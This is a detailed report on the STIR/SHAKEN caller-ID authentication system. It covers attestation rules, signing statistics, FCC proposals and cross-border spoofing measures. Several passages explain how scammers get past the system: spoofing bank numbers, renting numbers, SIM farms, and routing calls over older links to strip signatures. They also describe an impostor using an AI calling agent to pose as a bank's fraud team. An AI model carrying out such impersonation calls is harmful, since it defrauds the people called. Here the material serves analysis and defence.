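A signature would prove little if anyone could get a certificate, so the US system restricts who can have one. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry board established under ATIS in 2018, sets the rules. According to STI-GA's *Policy Decision Binder* (2025), trade associations appoint nine of the board's 12 members, and the other three come from AT&T, Comcast and Google. The FCC decided in 2020 that it didn't need a role in governance, but its 2026 proposal would give it more oversight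 of the board.

A Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, applies the board's rules. It checks each provider that wants to sign calls and gives those it approves a service provider code token, which is separate from the PASSporT. The provider presents this token to a certification authority, which issues the certificate. The FCC counted 11 approved certification authorities in April 2026. Certificates expire, and a provider needs a valid token to renew them, so a provider that loses its token will eventually be unable to sign calls.

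To qualify, a provider must have a current Form 499-A, an annual revenue filing, on record with the FCC, and an Operating Company Number, which identifies it within the industry. It must also be listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, having certified either that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or that it complies with the FCC's robocall mitigation requirements. Companies that manage toll-free numbers can qualify slightly differently.

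These conditions help establish that the applicant is a real phone company that has filed its paperwork, but they don't require anyone to examine its calls or customers. Small providers can also join for little money. According to STI-GA, the minimum annual fee for 2026 is $450, while the largest providers pay $97,500. Low barriers make sense because the system needs as many providers as possible to sign calls, but they also mean that holding a certificate is weak evidence of good behaviour.

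A standard certificate identifies the provider by a code but doesn't list the numbers the provider may sign for. This allows a provider to sign for a customer whose number came from another company. It also lets a dishonest provider give an A attestation to a call that falsely shows a bank's number, and the signature will pass every cryptographic check. The safeguards against this are the attestation rules and the threat of losing access to the system.

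### Whose certificate must be on the call

Until recently, a signature could name a company other than the one that had put the call on the network. Many providers, especially small ones, find it cheaper to have another company sign for them, such as a specialist that runs the software in the cloud or an intermediate provider further along the route. Some of these companies signed with their own certificates, and some also chose the attestation. TransNexus, which sells call authentication software, warned the FCC that robocallers could hide their calls among the others that an intermediate provider signed.

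Since September 18, 2025, an FCC rule has allowed providers to outsource only the technical act of signing calls. The provider with the duty to sign must make every attestation decision itself and have its calls signed with its own certificate. It must also have a written agreement with the company that signs for it.

The FCC's reasoning follows from the attestation criteria, since a signing company that has no relationship with the caller can't identify the customer or determine the customer's right to a number. The certificate requirement also lets investigators see from the signature which provider is responsible. INCOMPAS, a trade association, argued that the origin identifier could serve the same purpose. The FCC disagreed because investigators can't interpret the identifier unless the company that signed the call agrees to explain it.

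The rule seems to have greatly increased registration. TransNexus had estimated that about 64% of the providers claiming to have implemented STIR/SHAKEN weren't registered with the Policy Administrator. More than 550 providers joined in 2025, most of them between June and September as the deadline approached, compared with just over 100 in 2024. STI-GA reports that more than 1,900 providers now take part.

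The rule did not specify whom a provider has to know, so a provider's customer can be another phone company. Two trade associations, USTelecom and CTIA, and the company Numeracle asked the FCC to define "customer" as the person or organisation that starts the call. The FCC declined, saying this would depart from the ATIS standards and could disrupt arrangements that those standards allow.

### Two gaps in what the signer knows

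The FCC describes two common situations in which an originating provider lacks the knowledge that an A is supposed to represent.

A business may buy service from several phone companies and want its main number to appear on every call. Only one of those companies assigned the number. The others can identify the business, but their records don't show that it has a right to the number, so they usually give its calls a B attestation. The business can show that right with a letter of authorisation or with a delegate certificate, a digital proof provided by the company that assigned the number.

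A caller may buy service from a reseller, which buys phone service wholesale and sells it under its own name. The wholesale provider puts the calls on the network and signs them. The reseller has no duty to sign if it doesn't control the necessary network equipment. The wholesale provider knows the reseller but usually not the caller, and there may be several more resellers between the provider and the caller.

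ATIS allows a wholesale provider to give some calls from a reseller's customers an A rather than a B, even if it doesn't know who the caller is. If the provider assigned the number to the reseller, it can give an A without considering whether the person or business using the number has authority to do so. The same applies to companies that include calling in another service, such as a platform that doctors' offices use to contact patients. The signer knows the platform but would have to ask it which office made a call.

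Both gaps can affect the same call. In May 2026, the FCC published a proposal to close the reseller gap by requiring every company that directly serves callers to decide the attestation for their calls.

### Three calls that claim to come from a bank

An impostor might spoof the number on the back of a bank card. If the call comes from abroad without a usable signature, the US gateway provider should give it a C, because it has no relationship with the caller. If the impostor has an account with a US provider, that provider can identify its customer but has no evidence that the customer may use the bank's number. It should give the call a B, or it can refuse to carry calls from numbers it hasn't authorised.

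The impostor can get an A attestation only if the provider makes a mistake, accepts a false promise or is dishonest. A signature with a B or C is still valid. It proves which company signed the call, and the letter shows that this company has not confirmed the caller's right to the number. A phone that displayed "verified" for every valid signature would falsely reassure the person receiving this call.

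Now suppose the bank hires an outside call centre and lets it show the same number. The bank got the number from one provider, but the call centre uses another. The call centre's provider knows its customer but has no record connecting it to the number, so by default this call also gets a B. The genuine call and the spoofed one can carry the same attestation, so a terminating provider can't treat a B as proof of spoofing.

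SIP Forum's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities* (2020) examines arrangements of this kind. The bank's provider could issue a letter of authorisation listing the numbers the call centre may show, and the call centre's provider could give an A on that basis. That provider would have to check periodically that the letter was still valid, since the bank might end the contract. Sending a code to the number works better for a person's mobile than for a bank's main line, which a recorded menu may answer. The call centre could avoid the problem by renting a new number from its own provider, but customers wouldn't recognise it.

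In the third call, the impostor rents an ordinary number from a US provider and connects it to an AI calling agent, which says it is calling from the bank's fraud department. The provider can correctly give this call an A because it meets all three conditions. It puts the call on the network, it has an account for the impostor and has checked their identity, and it assigned the number to that account.

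The FCC describes an A attestation as the provider's claim that the number is not spoofed, and here that claim is true. The provider is not vouching for the customer's honesty. It also signs the call before anyone answers, so the signature can't cover the conversation. The basic PASSporT standard has an optional field that can link a token to the keys protecting the audio, but even if providers used it, a cloned or synthetic voice would pass through the protected connection like any other sound.

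The token also doesn't show who or what is speaking. It would be identical if the impostor made the call personally, or if someone else borrowed the phone. IETF's *VESPER Use Cases* (2025), a draft about a proposed extension, acknowledges that STIR mainly authenticates the number or the responsible provider and does not fully validate the person or business behind it.

The provider has a separate duty to know its customers and keep illegal calls off its network. If it discovers the fraud, it should stop the calls, because the attestation system has no level for a caller who is entitled to the number but probably lying. The FCC has proposed requiring proper customer checks for both A and B attestations, which would make it harder to rent numbers under a false identity. But an impostor who passed the checks, perhaps by using a real company set up for the purpose, would still qualify for an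 A.

An impostor's call can therefore receive a higher attestation than the bank's. The bank's own call centre may receive a B because its number came from another provider, while the AI agent receives an A. Anyone who reads the letters as a measure of the caller's honesty will then trust the impostor over the bank.

After the fraud, investigators can still learn from the A attestation that the number wasn't spoofed, and from the signature which provider signed the call. That provider should have a record of the customer. If the impostor went through a reseller, that record may lead only to the reseller, and investigators would then have to ask the reseller for the caller's name.

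An AI campaign that spreads its calls over 1,000 rented numbers could correctly receive an A attestation on every call. If those calls all carried an origin identifier unique to the customer, it could reveal that they came from a single source. But the ATIS guidance calls for customer-specific identifiers mainly when customers supply their own numbers. When the provider controls the numbers, as it does here, it may use one identifier for many customers. The terminating provider might then see properly signed calls from 1,000 numbers at the same phone company, with nothing in the tokens to distinguish the impostor's calls from those of other customers.

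## How many calls are signed, and can the signatures be trusted?

In the US, 54.8% of calls reached the terminating provider with a STIR/SHAKEN signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). This was the highest share since the company began publishing monthly figures in April 2021. Only 33.8% of calls arrived with an A attestation, the highest level.

The share of calls that are signed has swung widely. TransNexus told the FCC that it was 49% in October 2024. It had fallen to 38.0% by September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), and was back to 44.4% by December. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) recorded a rise of 5.5 percentage points in a single month. The number of providers signing calls grew by only 1.8% that month, so the rise probably came from a change at a few large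 companies, or in the mix of traffic TransNexus sees, more than from new signers. In May 2026 the FCC cited the fall from 49% to 38% as a sign that the problem might be worsening, but the share had already risen again by then.

The August shares for A, B and C are 33.8%, 5.7% and 8.0%. They add up to 47.5%, 7.3 points short of the total for signed calls. In July the shortfall was 6.3 points. TransNexus doesn't explain it. Some signatures may arrive damaged or without a usable attestation, but that is a guess. The share of signed calls that get an A is 62% with the unexplained calls included and 71% without them.

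### Why another company reports 85%

Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call analytics company, has published a much higher figure. TNS (2026) found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, and 93% of those signed calls had an A. So about 79% of calls between these carriers arrived with an A. Only 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers were signed.

The 85% figure covers calls that pass between seven companies: Verizon, UScellular, T-Mobile, Lumen, Comcast, Charter and AT&T. TransNexus counts the calls that hundreds of providers using its software receive from other providers. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) reports that these providers received signed calls from 1,557 other providers that month.

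The two results are compatible. A sample that drew 55% of its calls from TNS's large-carrier traffic and the rest from its small-carrier traffic would be 54.6% signed, almost exactly TransNexus's figure. The real mix is unknown, and it would also include calls between large and small carriers, which neither of these TNS figures covers.

The share of calls between large carriers that are signed seems to have leveled off, since TNS (2024) had already measured it at 85% in 2023. Whether a customer's phone company can check a caller's number therefore depends a good deal on the company and on who is calling.

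Both vendors sell remedies for the problem they measure. TransNexus sells signing software, and TNS launched a service for moving small carriers to IP a month before it announced its 2025 results. The two companies broadly agree about where signatures are missing, and their commercial interest is no reason to think they made the numbers up. But neither breaks its percentages down by carrier, so an outsider can't reproduce them.

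### Why so few phone companies sign

STI-GA (2026) counts about 1,900 providers authorised to sign calls. The Robocall Mitigation Database, in which a provider must file before others may accept its calls, held 10,872 filings on April 21, 2026, so only about one filer in six can sign calls under its own name.

The other five are not necessarily breaking the rules, because many filers have only non-IP equipment, which can't carry a signature, and many others are resellers. The share of calls that go unsigned may also differ from five in six, because a handful of carriers handle a large part of the traffic.

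Resellers that own no IP switching equipment are exempt from signing because they have nowhere to install the software. In October 2025 the FCC asked whether to repeal this exemption. By May 2026 it had decided that it couldn't, because the exemption follows from how the technology works, and proposed to write the exemption into its rules instead. The exemption would apply call by call, so a company could be exempt for the calls it resells and still have to sign the calls it originates on its own equipment. A reseller allowed to choose attestations through a wholesaler's software would not become responsible for signing as a result.

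Some companies seem confused about which exemption they are claiming. FCC staff found 338 filings that relied on an extension for providers unable to obtain the token needed for a certificate. In 272 of them, the provider said it didn't control the necessary network equipment, which is grounds for the reseller exemption, not the token extension. In another 57, the provider gave reasons the staff considered inadequate, such as relying on the next provider to sign. The FCC has proposed ending the token extension. The only other hardship extension is for small providers of satellite calls, and nine companies have claimed it.

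### How older equipment removes a signature

Suppose the bank's provider signs a call with an A, and an intermediate provider hands it to the next company over an older link. The SS7 message that sets up the call has fields for the calling and called numbers but none for the Identity header, which carries the signed token. The equipment at the boundary therefore copies the numbers and drops the token. The call may later return to an IP network, where another gateway writes a new INVITE with the right number but no signature.

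One such link anywhere on the route is enough to lose the signature, even if the bank and its customer both use modern phone services. Traditional switched lines made up 18 million of the 471 million US retail phone connections in June 2024, or less than 4%. Since nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, most signatures are probably lost on the links between phone companies rather than on old lines into homes.

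FCC rules partly compensate for this. The first intermediate provider to receive an unsigned call directly from the originating provider must sign it if it will pass the call on in IP form. But that signature can only be a C. If the call later loses it at a second non-IP link, no provider has to replace it.

Some providers may be choosing these routes on purpose. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and several other groups told the FCC that scam calls are deliberately routed over older links to remove signatures that might get them blocked. TransNexus has raised the same suspicion. As the FCC cites them, neither claim includes a measurement of how often this happens. Providers also routinely pick the cheapest route, which can unintentionally strip a signature.

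Out-of-band delivery would get around the old link by sending the token separately. The last provider that has the token uploads a copy over the internet to a server, while the call crosses the old link with only its calling and called numbers. The provider on the other side uses those numbers to find the token on the server, then downloads it and checks the signature as usual.

This works only if the companies at both ends take part and the lookup is fast enough not to delay the call. Matching a stored token to a call is also less reliable than sending the token inside the call. If an impostor spoofed the bank's number to a customer just as the bank was calling that customer, the bank's token could be matched to the impostor's call, though an impostor would rarely know when to try this. The privacy objection from Adei and colleagues, that stored tokens could leak, is more serious.

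The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that a non-IP provider can currently comply with FCC rules by upgrading or by certifying that it is helping to develop a solution. In April 2025, the FCC proposed replacing this arrangement with a two-year deadline for providers to move to IP or adopt an approved way of authenticating calls on older equipment (FCC, 2025).

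That proposal was still pending in May 2026. ATIS had warned the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations" and that the agency should analyse independently whether a solution was viable before requiring it. The FCC has also been pushing carriers to retire the old equipment, and in March 2026 it made copper lines easier to abandon. The two policies conflict somewhat, since a carrier that expects to scrap its switches in a few years has little reason to buy an authentication system for them.

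### Evidence of wrong attestations

Calls from invalid numbers are the cleanest test of whether providers attest honestly. No provider could have assigned such a number to a customer, so nobody has a right to show it, and an A attestation on the call must be wrong. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

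A provider that checked numbers before signing would be unlikely to do this so often, so many smaller carriers are probably giving an A to whatever their customers send. But the 57% is a share of invalid-number calls, not of these carriers' A attestations, and invalid-number calls may be a small part of their traffic.

The American Bankers Association and other trade groups analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation, but the combined figure is difficult to interpret. Every A was wrong, whereas a B could have been correct because it doesn't certify the caller's right to use the number. The B calls still aren't reassuring, since their providers let customers display these companies' numbers.

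Numeracle, a company that works on caller identity, told the FCC that 93.4% of robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers carried an A. The number appears to come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025), which reports that 93.4% of all the calls these providers signed had an A, whether or not they were robocalls. Numeracle also told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. That is a good reason not to treat an A as a sign that a call is legal, but it doesn't measure wrong attestations, because an illegal call from a properly rented number qualifies for an A.

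TransNexus's figures for prolific signers have similar limits. Each month it selects the ten providers with the highest percentage of robocalls among their signed calls, which favours companies that carry little else, however small. In July 2026 these ten gave an A to 98.6% of the calls they signed. In August they gave an A to 71% and a C to another 27%. A change this large suggests that different companies made the list, though those that stayed on it could have changed how they sign calls. If these providers were renting numbers to telemarketers, nearly all of the A attestations could be accurate.

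TransNexus advises terminating providers to consider the signer's reputation, and its data support that advice. An A attestation from a company whose customers mostly make robocalls deserves less weight than one from a carrier with millions of ordinary subscribers.

Some calls that the industry counts as badly attested follow the attestation rules. TNS includes calls from SIM farms (which it calls SIM boxes), where many real SIM cards let scammers call from inside a carrier's trusted network. The carrier has an account for each SIM and assigned the number itself, so an A attestation may well be correct. NCLC (2026), a US consumer law organisation, and two other groups made a similar point about rented numbers when they told the FCC that even A calls aren't always safe. Stricter signing would have caught the false bank numbers in the bankers' sample, but it would do little about calls from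 SIM farms or rented numbers.

### How much an A lowers the odds of a robocall

Despite these errors, the letters are somewhat informative. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. The rate for all calls was 3.2%.

Across all calls, the odds of robocalls to other calls are 3.2 to 96.8, or about 1 to 30. For calls with an A, they are 1.6 to 98.4, or about 1 to 61. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.49, so learning that a call has an A roughly halves the odds that it is a robocall. July's figures, 3.5% and 1.7%, give 0.48.

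The table applies August's percentages to 10,000 calls to show where the robocalls are. The fourth row is the total minus the first three.

| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Robocall share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |
| No signature, or no level reported | 5,250 | 182 | 3.5% |
| **All calls** | **10,000** | **320** | **3.2%** |

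About 17% of the robocalls have an A, compared with 34% of the other calls. That ratio is the same 0.49, and a terminating provider needs it to combine the attestation with other evidence. If the provider's software estimates a 20% chance of a robocall from the caller's recent traffic, an A would lower that to 11% and a C would raise it to 39%. This assumes that the attestation and the traffic pattern are independent evidence, which they may not be.

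The table also suggests that a missing signature is little help in identifying robocalls. Calls in the fourth row are robocalls about as often as calls in general, and less than half as often as calls with a C. We would expect this if older equipment strips signatures from good and bad calls alike.

This depends on what TransNexus means by "all calls". The 3.2% appears under a heading about signed robocalls, so it could refer only to signed calls. An A-level attestation would then still halve the odds that a call is a robocall, but only relative to other signed calls, and the data wouldn't cover unsigned ones. The arithmetic doesn't settle which reading is right, because the narrower one requires about 5% of the signed calls with no reported level to be robocalls, which is also plausible.

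A more important limit is that a robocall isn't necessarily a fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) defines robocalls as autodialled calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. That can include an appointment reminder from a doctor's office, but not a person who phones a customer and pretends to be the bank. An AI calling agent has an artificial voice, but TransNexus doesn't explain how it identifies robocalls, and it might miss an agent that holds a tailored conversation from a little-used number.

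So nobody can tell from these figures how far an A lowers the odds of fraud. It might lower them more than the ratio of 0.49 suggests, because lawful businesses make many of the robocalls that have an A, or less, because impostors have good reason to rent numbers. The ratio also describes the callers of August 2026. If more impostors switch from spoofing numbers to renting them, an A will become weaker evidence even if every provider follows the attestation rules.

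### The FCC's verdict and its proposed remedies

US law requires the FCC to assess every three years whether STIR/SHAKEN works. Its 2022 report found that the system was effective as designed and that its benefits depended on providers applying the standards properly, according to a later FCC order (2024). That is a narrow test, because a system can be effective as designed and still give little protection if providers don't use it properly.

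Before the second report, the FCC asked for comments on what standard it should use to judge effectiveness (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2025). TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that eight commenters complained about non-IP segments and five about improper A attestations.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal cites the second report, from December 2025, as acknowledging the problem of improper attestations. It also cites the report's finding that providers feed attestations into their analytics software, where wrong ones contribute to inaccurate blocking and labelling. An undeserved A attestation can therefore help an impostor's call get through, and one that is too low can get an honest call marked as spam.

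The FCC adopted the proposal on May 20, 2026, as a request for comments. None of it becomes binding without a further order.

The FCC proposes to turn the industry's definitions of A, B and C attestation into federal rules and to specify what counts as proof that a customer may use a number. A provider could rely on having assigned the number itself or on a delegate certificate. A customer's general promise would not be enough, and no evidence would be enough for a number that belongs on a "do not originate" list by default. The FCC would also prohibit providers from deliberately giving a call a higher or lower attestation than it deserves. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, says that some providers choose a lower one to attract less scrutiny.

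The FCC asks whether these changes would make attestations trustworthy enough to prohibit carriers from blocking calls with an A attestation or labelling them as spam. Legitimate callers would welcome such a rule. But an impostor using an AI calling agent and a rented number could correctly receive an A, and the rule would then require the terminating provider to deliver the call without a warning, even if its software had detected a suspicious pattern.

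For resold service, the FCC wants the reseller that deals directly with the caller to choose the attestation level. The originating provider would have to sign the call with that level. The reseller might pass on its choice through a delegate certificate, or it might need its own token and certificate.

This gives the decision to the company with the best information, but that company may also have the strongest reason to misuse it. A reseller that makes its money from robocallers could demand an A for every call, and the originating provider would have to sign without knowing whether the callers had any right to their numbers. The FCC acknowledges this concern, as well as a conflict with the ATIS standard, which allows only the originating provider to give a call an A or B. Resellers may also have trouble getting tokens. INCOMPAS, the trade association, argued in 2023 that many providers'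 business models don't let them obtain the company number they need for a token. ZipDX thinks resellers could get tokens if the FCC required it.

The proposals on unsigned calls would have the most visible effect. Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block any unsigned call that they received directly in SIP form and that showed a North American Numbering Plan number, except for emergency and other public safety calls. Gateway providers would not have to block unsigned calls from abroad, and calls arriving over non-IP links would still go through.

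The FCC reasons that an unsigned SIP call is presumptively unlawful because providers on IP networks already have to sign. As evidence that some don't comply, it cites ZipDX's finding that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks, in which investigators follow a suspect call back to its source. The FCC infers that the other 35% were unsigned, but some of them may have lost a signature on the way or had one from another company. The 35% also can't be applied to calls in general, because tracebacks concern suspected illegal calls, and *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, by TransNexus, cautions that they may not reflect the total volume of these.

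Providers could evade the blocking rule by sending calls over older, non-IP links, where an unsigned call isn't suspicious. The FCC therefore also proposes to prohibit them from intentionally choosing a non-IP route when they could use one that preserves the signature. It rejected a similar ban in 2020 because it didn't want to interfere with routing so early in the system's deployment. Intent will be hard to prove against a company that says it picked the cheapest route, so the FCC asks whether to hold providers liable regardless of intent. Even that rule might fail if a dishonest provider stopped connecting by IP altogether, because it would then have no other route to choose. The FCC also asks how to prevent this.

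Stricter treatment of unsigned and low-attestation calls could also hurt legitimate callers. Convo provides video relay calls, in which an interpreter connects a Deaf person using sign language on video with a hearing person on the phone. It told the FCC that it is not eligible for a token and that its voice provider intends to give its users' calls a C attestation. Convo fears that carriers will block these calls or mark them as spam. Another relay company, Sorenson, wants calls from certified video relay services to get an A automatically. The FCC asks whether fraudsters could exploit such a rule.

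Finally, every intermediate provider that received an unsigned call over a non-IP link would have to sign it before passing it on by SIP. These signatures could help investigators see where on a route the original signature was lost. They could also make TransNexus's monthly total much harder to interpret. Because they could only be C-level attestations, the share of signed calls could rise well above 54.8% even if no more callers had shown a right to the numbers they used.

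## What happens when a call crosses a border?

A STIR/SHAKEN signature made in one country usually isn't trusted in another. Each country that signs calls keeps its own list of organisations it trusts to issue certificates, and most countries don't sign calls at all. When an impostor abroad calls a US bank customer and fakes the bank's number, the only usable signature is normally one that a US phone company added when the call entered the country. Some governments are trying to connect their signing systems. Others have told phone companies to block calls from abroad that show a domestic number.

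### Why a Canadian signature fails in the US

Canada has required providers to sign internet-based calls since November 30, 2021, according to Mondaq's *CRTC suspends semi-annual STIR/SHAKEN status reports*. Canadian providers use the same standards as US ones, so a US provider can read the token on a signed Canadian call. But the check fails because the certificate's issuer is not among the certification authorities approved for the US.

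Canada has its own governance authority and its own approved certificate issuers. TransUnion (2025), a credit-reporting company, says it administers the Canadian system and issues certificates there. The US and Canadian systems don't automatically work together, and TransNexus' *U.S. — Canada cross-border SHAKEN* attributes this to the limits on who may sign. If US providers accepted certificates from any issuer, a fraudster could set up their own issuer.

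Connecting the Canadian and US systems has been slow. In December 2019, the heads of the two countries' regulators held the first official signed call across the border. *Joint statement by Ian Scott, Chairperson and CEO of the CRTC* (Scott and Pai, 2019) presented the call as evidence of their joint commitment to fighting spoofing. According to ATIS, the two governance authorities later agreed to coordinate enforcement and make it easier for each country to accept the other's signatures. But in 2023 the Risk Assurance Group, an industry association, told Ofcom that even two countries committed to STIR/SHAKEN had no credible plan for using it between them.

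STI-GA, the board that governs the US system, spent part of 2025 specifying Change Order 008, which would let providers in Canada and other countries validate US signatures automatically. The underlying standard kept changing during that work, and STI-GA expected to have the change order ready in early 2026. In May 2026 the FCC still described cross-border authentication as a possibility. As STI-GA describes it, the change order covers US calls that end abroad, so it would help Canadians who receive calls from the US but not Americans who receive calls from Canada.

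STI-GA has also set conditions for recognising other countries' systems. A foreign governance authority must have implemented STIR/SHAKEN consistently with the ATIS standards. STI-GA will review the authority's policies at length, and an outside agency will run background checks on the authority and the parties that set it up. STI-GA expected at least one application in 2026.

These conditions should keep out an authority that gives certificates to anyone, but they do less to ensure that attestations are accurate. If smaller US carriers often give A-level attestations to calls from numbers that nobody could have assigned, a background check on a foreign authority is unlikely to reveal whether its members do the same.

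A foreign company can avoid the recognition problem by joining the US system directly. Several applied in 2025, and STI-GA decided that a signer's location shouldn't matter as long as the signer signs only calls from US numbers. A call that begins in Manila can therefore arrive with a valid US signature if it shows a US number.

### What a gateway provider can honestly attest

If a call from abroad shows a US number and has no signature, the gateway provider must sign it before passing it on in IP form. The gateway can honestly give the call only a C rating, because it knows only which foreign company handed over the call. That company may be an intermediate provider, so the gateway may not know where the call began. The duty to sign doesn't cover calls that show foreign numbers.

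Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication* (2023) sought views on adopting a signing system in the UK. Under the proposal, a UK gateway would have recorded which provider sent it the call and, where possible, confirmed that the overseas provider was using the number. The check would have required other countries to have numbering databases that a UK company could query, and Ofcom accepted that it would often be impossible.

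Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) reports objections from UK phone companies to gateway signatures. TalkTalk said a gateway's signature shows only which company let the call into the UK, so it wouldn't stop a scam call from getting through. BT added that tracing and enforcement would begin only after the scammers had contacted their victim. Both companies are right that signatures wouldn't protect people during the call, but if complaints about scam calls keep leading back to the same gateway's signatures, the regulator has a reason to investigate that gateway.

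### Signing calls or blocking them at the border

In February 2024, Ofcom decided not to adopt signing for the time being. It thought signing could stop some harmful calls, but gave three reasons against it. Providers abroad don't have to follow UK rules, so most calls with foreign numbers would remain unverified. Signing wouldn't distinguish a UK mobile subscriber travelling abroad from a fraudster faking that subscriber's number. It would also be complex, expensive and slow to introduce, and Ofcom believed other measures might reduce spoofing sooner.

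Missing attestations would have mattered more in the UK than in the US, because under Ofcom's stricter plan a terminating provider would by default have refused to connect a call without one. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man use the UK's +44 country code but are outside Ofcom's authority. Refusing unsigned calls from these islands would have cut off legitimate callers, but accepting them would have left a loophole.

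Ireland's regulator set call signing aside in June 2023, partly because it works only on IP networks. Ofcom took the decision as a sign that a coordinated international system had become less likely. According to Altwlkany and colleagues, China has adopted its own caller identification standard as an alternative to STIR/SHAKEN. The standard took effect on November 1, 2024, and gives other countries another system to connect to.

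The table compares five countries. Each date is when the rule took effect, except for France, where the law was already in force by the date shown.

| Country | Rule | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Providers sign calls | June 2021 | 54.8% of calls signed in August 2026 |
| Canada | Providers sign calls | November 2021 | Regulator has suspended progress reports |
| France | Law requires authentication | By December 2023 | No enforcement as of February 2024 |
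| UK | Providers block calls from abroad showing UK landline numbers | January 2025 | Major providers block about 1% of incoming calls, using all measures |
| Italy | Providers reject calls from abroad disguised as Italian | November 2025 | 7.5 million rejected calls a day |

The Canadian regulator, the CRTC, had asked each provider to report every six months the number and percentage of IP calls it signed, and the same figures for calls whose signatures it checked (CRTC, 2025). Mondaq reports that the CRTC has since suspended these reports, though signing remains mandatory. According to the CRTC, Canadian providers have also had to take part in traceback since June 25, 2026, and they join when they receive their first request.

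The UK introduced border blocking in stages. According to its *Tackling scam calls*, Ofcom decided in November 2022 that providers should block most calls from abroad that carried a UK landline number as their Network Number. In January 2025, it extended this to the Presentation Number, which the recipient sees. Before the extension, TalkTalk had reported that calls to its contact centres fell by around 60% after it began blocking. When BT started blocking faked landline numbers at the border, it stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month.

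These effects are larger than any reported for signing, but they don't measure fraud. Calls to TalkTalk's contact centres are an indirect measure of scams. BT and the Italian operators counted attempted calls, and an automatic dialler that retries after each rejection would inflate the total.

Some fraudsters also seem to have adapted. BT blocked gradually fewer calls after July 2022, and it strongly suspected that scammers were switching to UK mobile numbers, which the rules exempted. The mobile carrier Three and the wholesale provider PXC later told Ofcom much the same.

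### The roaming problem

When a UK subscriber on holiday in Spain phones home, the call may enter the UK showing a UK mobile number. A call from a fraudster in Spain who has faked that number can look identical. Blocking both at UK gateways would stop travelling customers from calling home. Ofcom therefore exempted mobile numbers, which begin with +447, from border blocking.

Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) explains how a home carrier can distinguish its customers' calls from abroad from calls that fake a UK number. If a customer's phone is using a 4G or 5G voice connection abroad, the call goes back to the home carrier before it reaches the recipient. The carrier recognises its customer and checks the number as it handles the call, so a fraudster would find it difficult to fake a UK number on this route.

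Older 2G and 3G connections don't have this check built in. The visited network can use a set of standards called CAMEL to send calls made over them through the home carrier too, if the two carriers have arranged it. Otherwise it passes the call to international carriers, which deliver it to a UK gateway. The gateway may have no connection with the caller's home carrier and no way to check the number. Faked calls from fixed lines and internet services can use the same route.

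Gateways can instead check whether the phone is abroad. When a call arrives from another country with a domestic mobile number, the gateway queries the number's carrier while the call is being set up. If the carrier's records show the phone on a foreign network, the gateway lets the call through. If they show the phone in its home country, the number is almost certainly spoofed. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia use live checks of this kind.

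Checking that a subscriber is abroad does not establish that the subscriber is making the call. A fraudster could pass the check by faking the number of someone who is on holiday abroad. This would be unreliable with numbers chosen at random, because few subscribers are abroad at any moment, but it could work if the fraudster knew a subscriber's travel plans.

Ofcom decided against live checks for the UK. People there can keep their number when they change carrier, so a gateway might have to send its query through several companies while the caller waited. A central database would avoid some of the delay, but it would list every UK customer currently abroad, and someone would have to secure and oversee it. Ofcom also expects 2G and 3G roaming to decline, which would reduce the benefit of the checks.

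Ofcom decided that, from July 15, 2027, the first UK provider to handle a call from abroad with a +447 number should mark the number as withheld, unless the call came by a route that verifies it. The call will still go through, but the recipient won't see a UK number. Ofcom had also proposed that carriers route more 2G and 3G calls through travellers' home networks, which could restore genuine numbers. It dropped this proposal as too costly, so some travellers' calls will appear as withheld. Companies that offer virtual +447 numbers raised concerns because their customers' calls may legitimately start in a data centre abroad.

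The consumer organisation Which? disputed Ofcom's claim that blocking unverified calls would be too onerous, and pointed out that Ofcom hadn't estimated the cost. Ofcom replied that blocking might be effective but could cut off genuine customers who still depend on 2G and 3G.

The number of faked calls is probably large. UK mobile networks received about six times as many calls from abroad with +447 numbers as they knew to be genuine, and the ratio ranged from about four to 13 between carriers. At the average ratio, about five in six of these calls were not known to be genuine, but that share includes calls from virtual numbers, so it doesn't measure how many were fake. Ofcom estimates that tens or even hundreds of millions of calls a year use faked UK mobile numbers.

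### How SIM boxes make foreign calls domestic

Blocking and roaming checks both depend on a call arriving at the border as a phone call. A SIM box bypasses both checks. The conversation enters the country as ordinary internet data, and the box, which holds local SIM cards, places a new call on a domestic mobile network. The recipient's carrier sees a call from a local subscriber because the number is real, the SIM is in the country and the call did not pass through a gateway.

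People originally used SIM boxes to avoid the fees that carriers charge for delivering international calls. The industry news site Commsrisk reports that a UK Supreme Court ruling made this practice illegal. A SIM farm uses similar equipment, and its operator may be in the same country as the victims. Ofcom mentions SIM farms as one way scammers get UK numbers, which they may use briefly and discard.

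During INTERPOL's Operation Red Card, which began in 2024, police made more than 300 arrests across Africa. In South Africa they arrested 40 people and seized more than 1,000 SIM cards, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. At ten calls per card, those cards would be enough for the AI campaign of 10,000 calls described earlier.

### What unused phone numbers recorded in 65 countries

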